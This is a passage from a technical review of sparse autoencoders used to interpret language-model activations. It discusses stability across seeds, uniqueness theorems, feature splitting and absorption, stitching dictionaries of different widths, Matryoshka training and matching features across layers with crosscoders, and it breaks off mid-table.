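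A latent in a crowded region could have matched a nearby direction by chance, so Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents are active on the same tokens. The median correlation between the activations of matched stable latents was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. So stable latents recur individually across dictionaries, and a shared subspace can explain only the unstable ones.

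### Several equally good dictionaries

Curved shapes such as the circle of weekdays show most clearly how several dictionaries can be equally good. Suppose the activations are spread evenly over a circle, and an SAE has three latents pointing to 0°, 120° and 240°. With b_dec at zero, it can rebuild every point exactly with at most two latents active. A second SAE with latents at 60°, 180° and 300° does just as well, and its average penalty on latent values is the same because it is a rotated copy of the first. The highest cosine similarity between a latent in one dictionary and a latent in the other is cos 60°, or 0.5, so no latents match by the usual threshold.

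A fixed rule still converts one description into the other. The latent values in the first dictionary determine the point on the circle, which determines the values in the second. So the two dictionaries give equivalent descriptions of the activations, and these conflict only if we treat each latent as a separate unit of meaning.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a curved shape. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents spans the space around the shape, and the same group is active at every point. In "tiling", different latents cover different stretches of the shape. "Dilution" is a form of tiling in which many overlapping latents are active at once, more than the shape requires.

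To find out which of these occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. Reconstructing each shape took well over as many latents as the shape has dimensions, which suggests dilution. For years, most SAEs had some latents that depended on the last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

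Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the disagreement between seeds, since many different tilings can cover the same shape. They recommend interpreting groups of latents rather than single latents. Cosine similarity finds these groups poorly, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, so they model which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. On Llama, this method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels.

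Greater sparsity can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the seven weekdays lie on the circle and only one latent may be active at a time. Seven latents can then reconstruct every day exactly only if each latent points to a different day. This fits the table above, where TopK SAEs with fewer active latents were more stable.

### What uniqueness theorems assume

Most theorems that guarantee a unique dictionary limit how its directions may depend on one another. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the rest. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the standard result that if the spark exceeds 2k, no activation has two different descriptions with at most k active latents. Subtracting one such description from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions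 that equals zero, which a spark above 2k rules out.

The three latents on the circle have a spark of 3, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The condition therefore holds only for k = 1. Features that share a plane, like the 20 in the synthetic model, violate the condition if two can be active at once.

Unique descriptions do not yet make the dictionary itself unique. For that, Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that also requires exact reconstruction with at most k active latents, and enough different combinations of them in the data. For a dictionary with m latents, the theorem guarantees that a suitable set of examples exists with

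k × (number of ways to choose k latents from m)²

members. With m = 3 and k = 1, that is nine examples. With m = 16,384 and k = 64, as in Gerasimov's SAEs, it is a number with more than 360 digits. Fewer examples might be enough, but the theorem does not say so. Real SAEs also leave part of the variance unexplained, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical. Bhalla and colleagues use a condition that is easier to check in one of their theorems. It requires every two directions to have an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.0079 for k = 64. By the formula for minimum interference that Javidnia uses, 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared cosine of at least 0.00124, so some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.035. No dictionary of this size can therefore meet the condition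 for k above 14. When a dictionary fails the condition, this theorem can't rule out other dictionaries that fit equally well, though there may not be any.

Even two identical dictionaries can describe the same activation differently. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each description can use at most two of them (k = 2). The activation (4, 4) equals 4 · (1, 0) + 4 · (0, 1) and also 1 · (1, 0) + 5 · (0.6, 0.8). Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen on a whole range of inputs. Matching decoder directions is therefore not enough, so they propose comparing the latent values as well.

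They also replace the classical conditions with weaker ones that concern only combinations of latents that occur in the data. For each such combination, the norm of the reconstruction must be close to the norm of the vector of latent values, and no two latents may always be active together. They prove that the descriptions are nearly unique under these conditions. Their modified SAE, which allows negative latent values, was more stable and had lower reconstruction error than a standard TopK SAE.

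A theorem about the best possible dictionary also doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE loss. But in a small test by Song and colleagues, with 16 true features in eight dimensions and three active at a time, a TopK SAE learned directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones. A ReLU SAE scored 0.63. Random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the ReLU SAE had learned almost nothing about the individual features.

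### Making dictionaries agree

Researchers have tried to raise stability by restricting the dictionary, changing the training data or combining several runs. The simplest restriction is the penalty on latent values, but the ReLU SAE in the table, which uses it, explains six percentage points less variance than the TopK SAE with about as many active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried a loss that gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little, which reduced instability but made the reconstruction substantially worse.

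Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs for image models in 2025. These SAEs tie each direction to typical examples from the training data, which leaves less room for arbitrary choices. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get them to reconstruct text activations competitively.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* puts the latents in a fixed order and trains the first few to reconstruct the activation as well as possible on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. PCA orders its directions in a similar way. The ordering gives each latent a definite role, but it cannot break a true symmetry. If the activations evenly fill a circle, for example, every direction is an equally good choice for the first latent.

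Seonglae Cho and colleagues changed the training data instead. They argued in 2025 that ordinary text collections contain material unlike anything the model learned from, and reported that SAEs trained on the model's own generated text agreed better across seeds. A dictionary trained this way may miss features that rarely occur in the model's output. An SAE for detecting responses to unusual or hostile prompts, for example, would need those prompts in its training data.

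Ensembles combine several SAEs trained with different seeds. In the simplest version, which Soham Gadgil and colleagues proposed in 2025, the combined dictionary contains all the latents from every SAE. Eight SAEs give a dictionary eight times as wide, with many near-copies of the stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this growth by pooling latents from several SAEs. They drop any latent whose similarity to one already in the pool is 0.7 or more, and keep the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. Brief further training on about two million tokens then adapts these latents to one another. The resulting SAE had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. On standard tests, its probing score rose slightly from 0.656 to 0.673, and its automatic interpretation score from 0.818 to 0.850. Its scores on two tests of how well latents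 isolate a concept fell from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

Pooling requires several training runs instead of one, although a modest number is enough. The further training also made some of the selected latents less likely to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. If so, a dictionary made only of stable latents would leave out part of what the activations contain.

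### Stable and wrong

A latent that recurs in 95 other dictionaries is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights and confirmed that stability depends on what the network has learned. Few latents were stable across a wide range of similarity thresholds. Automatic explanations of these latents could still score highly, so a plausible explanation is weaker evidence than recurrence that a latent reflects something the network has learned.

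But every run has the same objective and the same text, so every run can make the same mistake. If blue things and squares always appeared together in the training text, every run could learn the combined latent from the earlier example, and that latent would be stable even if the network represented colour and shape separately. The penalty on latent values improves stability in general, but it would make this error more likely because it favours the combined latent.

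Setting k too low can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may indicate "consistent but incomplete feature recovery". PCA, an extreme case, has no random seed and returns the same directions every time, apart from their signs, but this is no reason to think that a network uses its principal components as features.

An unstable latent may still match a true feature. In another synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave the SAE 160 latents for 80 true features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77. The spare latents provided several good candidates for the same feature, and these candidates differed between runs. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report stability across seeds, but to present the latents as one valid approximate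 decomposition, not as the true features.

Stability also doesn't establish that the network uses a latent in its computation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this by checking whether removing a latent has the same effect on the output as removing its match from another seed. In DINOv2, an image model, a larger share of matched pairs passed at layer 11 than at layer 6.

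## Do dictionaries of different widths describe the same features?

Dictionaries trained with different seeds give competing descriptions, and neither has priority. Dictionaries of different widths might instead be compatible, with the wide one adding detail to the narrow one as a street map adds detail to a map of towns. We could then use whichever level of detail suited the question. But a wide dictionary might also divide the activations differently, so that its latents are not finer versions of the narrow dictionary's latents.

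### Splitting

Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported an orderly case in 2023 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal. They trained dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model. The narrowest had one latent for base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The next had three, and the widest had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the third until they decoded some of the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Together the three seemed to cover everything the single latent did.

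This is called feature splitting. The finer distinctions can affect the model's predictions. After a single digit, for example, the model predicts something other than a digit, because the tokenizer usually combines two adjacent digits into one token.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as several specific latents jointly covering a broad latent's inputs with little overlap. We can then recover the narrow dictionary's description by replacing each specific latent with the broad one. Weekdays in GPT-2 come close to this. Bussmann and Leask report in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* that a dictionary with 768 latents has a latent for weekdays in general, while one with 49,152 has latents for individual days. The general latent lies near the average of these, although the wide dictionary also has latents that cover several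 days.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an ideal list of features, and that narrower dictionaries summarise clusters of them. But they noticed that the pattern across widths was "more complex than a tree", because latents merged as well as split.

### Gaps and mixtures

A wide dictionary can also keep a general latent that fails to activate on some of the tokens it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs that seems to detect tokens starting with S. It does not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent for "short" activates instead. The direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation is about five times as high, so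 it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed this component, deleting the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". The activation is w₁ + w₂ for "short" and w₁ for other words starting with S. A dictionary containing w₁ and w₂ describes "short" with the values 1 and 1, which sum to 2. If we replace w₂ with (w₁ + w₂)/√2, that latent alone reconstructs the activation with a value of √2, about 1.41. The reconstruction is still exact and the penalty is lower, so training favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short".

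Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the highest average rates were about 0.35.

Absorption changes what a latent responds to, but not necessarily its direction. "Starts with S" in a narrow dictionary may become "starts with S, except 'short'" in a wide one. The two latents could still have a cosine similarity of 1, so comparing their directions would not reveal the change. In the example, we can still convert between the descriptions, because the strength of "starts with S" is f₁ + f₂/√2. But to use such a rule in practice, we would have to know which latents respond to the missing cases.

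Making the dictionary narrower causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together. Suppose a single latent has to represent both a parent feature w₁ and a child feature w₂, and the child is present in 20% of the cases where the parent is. The reconstruction error is lowest when the latent points along w₁ + 0.24w₂, so the latent for the parent also contains some of the child.

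To look for this in language models, they added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. The directions of the old latents shifted along those of the new ones by more than chance would predict. The shift was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. A narrow dictionary's directions therefore depend partly on the features it has no room for, so we cannot expect to find them unchanged in a wider one.

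### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues compared widths more systematically, using eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Each is twice as wide as the one before, from 768 to 98,304 latents. Their method, SAE stitching, rebuilds an activation with a set of latents L₀ from one SAE and a set L₁ from another:

x̂ = αb₀ + (1 − α)b₁ + Σᵢ f₀ᵢd₀ᵢ + Σⱼ f₁ⱼd₁ⱼ

α = |L₀| / (|L₀| + |L₁|)

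Here i runs over L₀ and j over L₁, b₀ and b₁ are the two SAEs' constants, and α is the share of latents that come from the first SAE. Every latent keeps the value its own encoder gives it.

Suppose we add one latent from a wide SAE to a narrow one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies something the narrow SAE lacked. If the error rises, the narrow SAE probably already represented the same information, and the reconstruction now counts it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classify the latents by cosine similarity. They call a latent "novel" if its similarity to every latent in the narrow SAE is below 0.7, and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise. For two Gemma SAEs, they lowered the threshold to 0.4.

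Bussmann and Leask give the results of adding each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the one with 768:

| Type of latent | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

The threshold correctly predicts whether the error rises or falls for 80% of the latents. It is more reliable for novel latents. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the narrow SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, responds to words like "suggest". Almost a third of the reconstruction latents also lower the error, however, so a latent with a similar counterpart is not necessarily redundant. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary.

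Novel latents make up 43% of the wider dictionary in this pair. Different seeds cannot explain most of them, because Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a match when the two SAEs had the same width. Adding all the novel latents lowered the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two SAEs, so the narrow dictionary was incomplete as well as coarse.

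The reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues link two latents from different SAEs if their similarity exceeds the threshold, and swap each connected group as a whole. They moved in steps from 768 latents to 12,288, first adding novel latents and then swapping groups. The additions raised the number of active latents, and the swaps usually lowered it. Both operations reduced the error on average, although most individual swaps increased it.

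The mixtures along the path also work, so we can combine latents from separately trained SAEs in one reconstruction, as long as we don't count the same information twice. This is more informative than the performance at the end of the path, which had to be close to the wider SAE's because nearly all of its latents are in place by then.

Bussmann and Leask also combined the novel latents from several widths into a single dictionary, which they called "Frankenstein's SAE". After they retrained its directions, a version with about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But the combined dictionaries use far more latents at once. One with 10,485 latents had an average of 110 active, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. An ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have a lower error, so the comparison does not show that the combined dictionary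 is better.

### Six latents or nine

When one narrow latent is linked to several wide ones, the wide dictionary refines the narrow one. Leask and colleagues also found wide latents linked to more than one narrow latent. Their example of coloured shapes, with six latents in the narrow dictionary and nine in the wide one, shows how this can happen.

Suppose the colours and shapes have perpendicular directions of length one. The latent for blue squares then has direction (blue + square)/√2. As with "short", a single value of 1.41 replaces two values of 1, which lowers the sparsity penalty by 29% and halves the number of active latents. An SAE with six latents has too few to represent all nine combinations separately. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, it would take 200 latents to represent each colour and shape but 10,000 to represent each combination, so only a very wide dictionary could include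 all the combinations.

Each combined latent has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with its colour and with its shape, just enough to link it to both. These links join all 15 latents into one connected group, in which every narrow latent has three links and every wide latent has two. "Blue square" belongs under "blue" as much as under "square", so the two dictionaries can't be arranged in a single tree. The wide dictionary recombines the narrow one's features rather than refining them.

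The two descriptions are still consistent. We can recover the strength of "blue" by adding the values of the three blue latents and dividing by √2, but converting in the other direction can fail. An activation that represents a blue square and a red circle is the sum of four directions, and a blue circle with a red square would give the same sum. The nine-latent dictionary can describe this activation either way with equal sparsity, so a researcher might infer which colour goes with which shape, although the activation does not contain that information.

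Links of this kind rule out a single tree for all widths, but not a network in which a latent may have several parents. It is unclear how common these links are. Leask and colleagues say that splitting occurs in some cases and that some latents have several counterparts in a narrower dictionary. They draw a few connected groups but don't count how often either happens. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, linked dictionaries with 30 to 10,000 latents in a small model trained on children's stories. They often found latents with several parents, and kept only the strongest link for each to draw a tree.

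Counting links would not settle the question by itself. A latent that mixes two perpendicular features reaches a similarity of 0.7 with both only if the mixture is almost exactly even. An equal mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would have no links and would count as novel. The opposite error is also possible, because two similar latents in the narrow dictionary can both match a latent in the wide one that combines nothing.

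### Taking latents apart

The dictionary with 49,152 latents has a latent for references to Albert Einstein. This latent's highest similarity to any latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary is 0.39, so it counts as novel under the stitching rule. But the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary include ones for scientists, prominent figures and Germany, which suggests that the Einstein latent combines several concepts the smaller dictionary already represents.

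To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the directions of the first. It reconstructs each of the 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using four on average, and explains 55% of the variance. They then gave GPT-4o-mini explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

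The meta-latents for Einstein concern science, prominent figures, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Their values range from 0.19 to 0.31. If their directions were perpendicular, they would together account for about 37% of the squared length of Einstein's direction. In an earlier forum post on the method, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bussmann, Pearce and Leask accept that the rest may represent something unique to Einstein.

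The meta-latents closely resemble latents from narrower SAEs. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents with the nearest directions from those SAEs and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. This supports the idea that wide latents combine narrow ones. But the two methods group the wide latents differently. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask linked latents of the wide SAE that share a meta-latent, and separately linked those that resemble the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. Only 29% of the links were the same.

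One commenter on the post objected that a meta-SAE might lossily decompose even an ideal dictionary by discarding rare properties. The reply was that the latents of an ideal dictionary would have no structure for a meta-SAE to find. A rough calculation suggests that the structure here is real. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would account for only about 5% of the squared length. Training would raise this figure, but probably not to the observed 55%.

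We still cannot infer from structure among the directions which units the network uses. A network could represent Einstein as a single unit and give that unit a direction related to both "German" and "scientist", because he was both. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask do not claim to have found the true atoms, and they point out that a meta-SAE as wide as the original SAE would learn the original latents again. The result of decomposing latents therefore also depends on a width that the researcher chooses.

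Another commenter noted that a meta-SAE gives every latent equal weight, however rarely the latent is active. A meta-SAE should therefore describe rare concepts in more detail than an ordinary narrow SAE does, and common concepts in less. The researchers found this plausible but had not tested it.

The same uncertainty affects absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) observes that only the reconstruction term in the SAE loss is directly tied to the model's behaviour. The sparsity term expresses a preference for sparse descriptions, and it drives both absorption and the combined latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that researchers measure absorption against probes they trained themselves, not against the model's own units. If the network merges "short" with "starts with S", a dictionary that does the same describes the network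 correctly.

### Training the widths together

Instead of comparing separate dictionaries, researchers can train several widths at once. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has one ordered list of latents. For each chosen width m, the first m latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and the loss adds up the errors:

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

In the earlier example, suppose the narrowest level contains only the latent for "starts with S". If the latent does not activate on "short", that level reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the latent has its proper value of 1, the error is 1. The gap therefore adds error that it would not add in an ordinary SAE.

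Bussmann and colleagues trained such an SAE on Gemma 2 2B with nested widths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They compared it with a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of activations, here at 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

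In another pair of SAEs, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka directions and 55% of the ordinary ones, so nested training seems to reduce recombination without eliminating it. Training with five widths took about 50% longer. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that each training step took about 25% longer with a similar method. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage over other SAEs in models of chess and Othello, where researchers can check the latents against the known state of the board.

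With nested training, deleting the later latents from the wide description gives the narrow one, so the two agree by construction. This agreement doesn't show that the network organises its features in the same levels, because researchers choose the widths and the training objective then selects one of the possible hierarchies.

The narrow levels also mix correlated features, as any narrow SAE does. *Feature Hedging* therefore gives each level its own weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts part of the child feature from the parent's encoder and hedging adds some, so the two errors can cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level recovered the features almost perfectly. On Gemma, weighting each level 0.75 times as much as the next wider level improved several scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. But a single weight per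 level cannot balance the errors for every latent.

Matryoshka training has since become common. Google's Gemma Scope 2, for example, uses it for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). *HiPACE* (2026) uses a simplified model to derive how nested training should change absorption, but the derivation has to assume that the first latent lines up with the parent feature, and hedging is a reason to doubt that.

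*C²R* (2026) instead penalises an SAE for spreading one feature over several latents, to reduce splitting and absorption together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds that SAE latents can usually be grouped into sensible hierarchies, but that parents and children are often not active together as they should be. Matryoshka SAEs leave the parent inactive less often, but remain prone to a "soft" absorption that affects how strongly the parent is active. The paper suggests that solving this may require less sparse dictionaries. It also proposes that researchers set the top levels of the hierarchy themselves and let training discover the rest.

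## Can a feature be followed from one layer to the next?

Dictionaries for different layers describe different activations, unlike dictionaries that differ only in seed or width. Each layer has its own activation space, so a direction in one layer may not mean the same thing in another.

In a transformer, the residual stream connects these spaces. It is a running vector for each token. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both modules add their outputs to the vector:

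x_after = x_before + attention output + MLP output

If neither the attention output nor the MLP output has a component along some direction, the residual stream's component in that direction stays the same. This gives us a reason to compare directions across layers, but the model can also move a feature to a new direction, so researchers also use two other comparisons. Every token has an activation at every layer, so they can check whether latents from different layers are active on the same tokens. They can also remove a latent at one layer and see which latents change at the next.

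### Latents that persist

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran ten million tokens through GPT-2 Small and its existing SAEs, which have 24,576 latents per layer, and correlated the activations of every pair of latents in neighbouring layers. They say a latent passes through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer is at least 0.95, and disappears otherwise. A latent appears if no latent in the previous layer correlates with it that strongly.

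More than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and this share rises to 80% in the later layers. Some last much longer, such as a latent for "panic" that has a counterpart in every layer from 0 to 6, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between neighbouring layers. Others seem to combine earlier latents. One latent for Estonia is almost never active unless two latents in the previous layer, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, are also active.

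The turnover figures probably overstate how much the network itself changes between layers. Balcells and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.95 by judging when the automatic explanations of two latents seemed equivalent, not by comparing two dictionaries for the same layer. Lim and colleagues did compare dictionaries for the same layer, trained with different seeds. The stable latents they matched had a median correlation of 0.90, so at least half would fail the 0.95 threshold. The two studies used different models and SAEs, so we cannot simply subtract the mismatch between seeds from the turnover between layers.

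Balcells and colleagues also asked whether disappearing features were still in the next layer but missing from its SAE. They measured the component of that SAE's reconstruction error along the old latent's direction. They found no sign of the missing features and suggest that these may have split or merged. But this check would also miss a feature that had moved to a new direction.

### Matching by direction

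Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match latents from the SAE weights alone, without running any text. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the latents' directions in two layers, they look for the one-to-one pairing π that minimises

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − b_π(i)‖²

They first multiply each direction by its latent's activation threshold, because activation vectors grow longer in deeper layers and the thresholds grow with them. This improved the matches.

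A one-to-one pairing gives every latent a partner, so it cannot represent a latent appearing or vanishing, and a missing counterpart shows up only as a large distance. In Gemma 2 2B, a language model compared the descriptions of paired latents. It judged that almost no pairs in the first layers had the same meaning, but the share rose after layer 10. Differences between the SAEs may partly explain the poor early matches. The SAEs for layers 2, 3 and 4 average 141, 59 and 125 active latents, and matching improved when the researchers chose SAEs with more similar numbers.

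Another test skipped a layer by passing the previous layer's latent values to the matching latents in the next dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this did little harm to the model's predictions. But reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked at least as well, so the test may mainly show that later layers change the residual stream only slightly.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, also look for a latent's origin within the layer. They compare its direction with those of latents for the residual stream before the layer and for the outputs of the two modules. The highest cosine similarities suggest where it came from:

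| Similarity to residual stream before | Similarity to a module's output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | carried over |
| high | high | changed by the layer |
| low | high | new |
| low | low | unexplained |

Linking these matches across layers produces a feature-flow graph. Laptev and colleagues studied how the origins of latents vary with depth in Gemma 2 2B by checking which of an active latent's matches were active on the same token. Across all layers, the largest group of latents had no active match. These latents were especially common in layers 0 to 5, and the pattern was fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16, a growing share of latents had an active match only in the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer seemed to come from the MLP alone.

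In GPT-2, by contrast, turnover increased with depth. The studies differ in their criteria for matching latents as well as in their models. Laptev and colleagues require only that the match be active on the same token, while a correlation of 0.95 requires the two latents' activations to rise and fall almost in proportion. A latent in a late layer could therefore count as carried over by one criterion and new by the other.

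A matched latent may still have little influence on its supposed successor. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for influence first and checked cosine similarity afterwards. In Pythia 160M, they searched for a latent after layer 7 and a latent in layer 8's MLP output that together predict a latent after layer 8. In 38,125 of these triples, removing the MLP latent changed the target by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of those 38,125, the target's cosine similarity to both predecessors was below 0.7.

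High similarity still predicted strong effects, which appeared in 70% of triples where the MLP latent and the target had a similarity of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all triples. In Gemma 3 4B, 54% of strong effects had both similarities below 0.7, although Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

The 88% means that a graph built from cosines can leave out most of the strong influences between layers. It is not an error rate for following features, because one latent can influence another without representing the same feature. For example, a latent for sheep may help activate one for lamb.

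### Matches in a chain

Laptev and colleagues follow features across many layers by chaining matches between neighbouring layers, because direct matches between distant layers are hard to find. We can check a chain by matching layer 1 to layer 2 and layer 2 to layer 3, then comparing the result with a direct match from layer 1 to layer 3.

Suppose latents a, b and c belong to layers 1, 2 and 3, and their directions lie in one plane of the residual stream at 0°, 40° and 80°. Their similarities are

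cos(a, b) = cos 40° = 0.77

cos(b, c) = cos 40° = 0.77

cos(a, c) = cos 80° = 0.17

Both adjacent matches pass the usual threshold of 0.7, but the direct match fails. Now suppose layer 3 also has a latent d at −30°. The direct match for a is then d, with a similarity of 0.87, but b still matches c because d is 70° away from b. The chain therefore leads from a to c, while the direct match leads from a to d, even though every match passes the threshold.

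This violates the cocycle condition. Unlike the three arcs of the week, which had no moment in common, the three layers share every token, so the matches themselves must be inconsistent.

A stricter threshold would prevent the problem. The angle between the first and last directions in a chain is at most the sum of the angles between consecutive directions. To guarantee a similarity of 0.7 between the first and last, each match needs a similarity of at least 0.92 in a chain of two steps and 0.987 in a chain of five. If the directions change in unrelated ways at each step, the similarities roughly multiply, so 0.84 is enough for two steps and 0.93 for five.

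The same bound applies to correlations, because a correlation is the cosine between two lists of values after subtracting each list's mean. From layer 0 to layer 5, the "panic" latents in adjacent layers have correlations of 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. The corresponding angles add up to about 50°, so the first and last latents must have a correlation of at least about 0.64. It is probably closer to the product of the five correlations, 0.92.

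Chains of cosine matches can be much weaker. In one flow graph about particle physics, a latent's cosine similarity to its match in the previous layer is only 0.30, an angle of 73°. Laptev and colleagues interpret this step as the MLP adding new meaning to an existing feature. Another graph traces a latent for London back to latents about fashion. Earlier researchers had found that strongly amplifying the London latent made the model write about fashion. This supports a connection between the London and fashion latents but does not show that the chain follows a single feature.

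Balagansky and colleagues ran a version of the consistency test on Gemma 2 2B. They matched latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 to latents in every later layer, both directly and through a chain of pairings. A language model then rated how similar the matched latents' descriptions were. The chains gave adequate matches for nearby layers, but their results diverged from direct matching over longer distances.

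They did not report how often the two methods chose the same latent. We can't infer this from average ratings, since two different latents may have equally good descriptions. The test would also need a seed baseline, since chains of matches between three SAEs for the same layer can fail too.

### One dictionary for several layers

Researchers can avoid matching altogether by training one dictionary on several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, call this a crosscoder. If xₗ is a token's activation at layer l, the crosscoder computes

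f = ReLU(Σₗ Wₗxₗ + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, the W and D matrices are encoders and decoders, and b and cₗ are constants. Training minimises

Σₗ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖dᵢₗ‖

where dᵢₗ, column i of Dₗ, is latent i's direction at layer l. Each latent has one value per token but a separate direction at every layer. The latents a, b and c could therefore become a single latent whose direction turns by 40° per layer.

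Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a lower loss and needed far fewer active latents to describe all the layers together. But at large scale, the crosscoder took about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. The directions of its latents were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially even where the latents remained strong. A low cosine similarity between directions in different layers is therefore weak evidence that a feature has ended.

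A crosscoder always passes the consistency test, because latent 50 at layer 1 is latent 50 at every other layer by definition. This can hide real differences between layers. Suppose a feature has strengths 1 and 1 on two tokens at one layer, and 1 and 3 at the next. A single latent cannot reproduce this, because the ratio between its strengths on the two tokens must be the same at both layers. The difference becomes reconstruction error, or a second latent represents it.

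The loss also doesn't require a latent to mean the same thing at every layer. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of four models. When they set one layer's input to zero at a time, they found that a latent's value depended on only about two layers on average. This was despite most latents having directions of similar length at nearly all eight layers, which would seem to suggest that they represent features shared by those layers.

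That measurement shows where the encoder gets its information, not where the feature is present. If all eight layers contain a feature, the encoder may need to read it from only one. Demou and colleagues found more direct evidence of a problem when they used latents to classify texts in six tasks. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Crosscoder | Linked layers | Linked layers, masking |
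|---|---|---|---|---|
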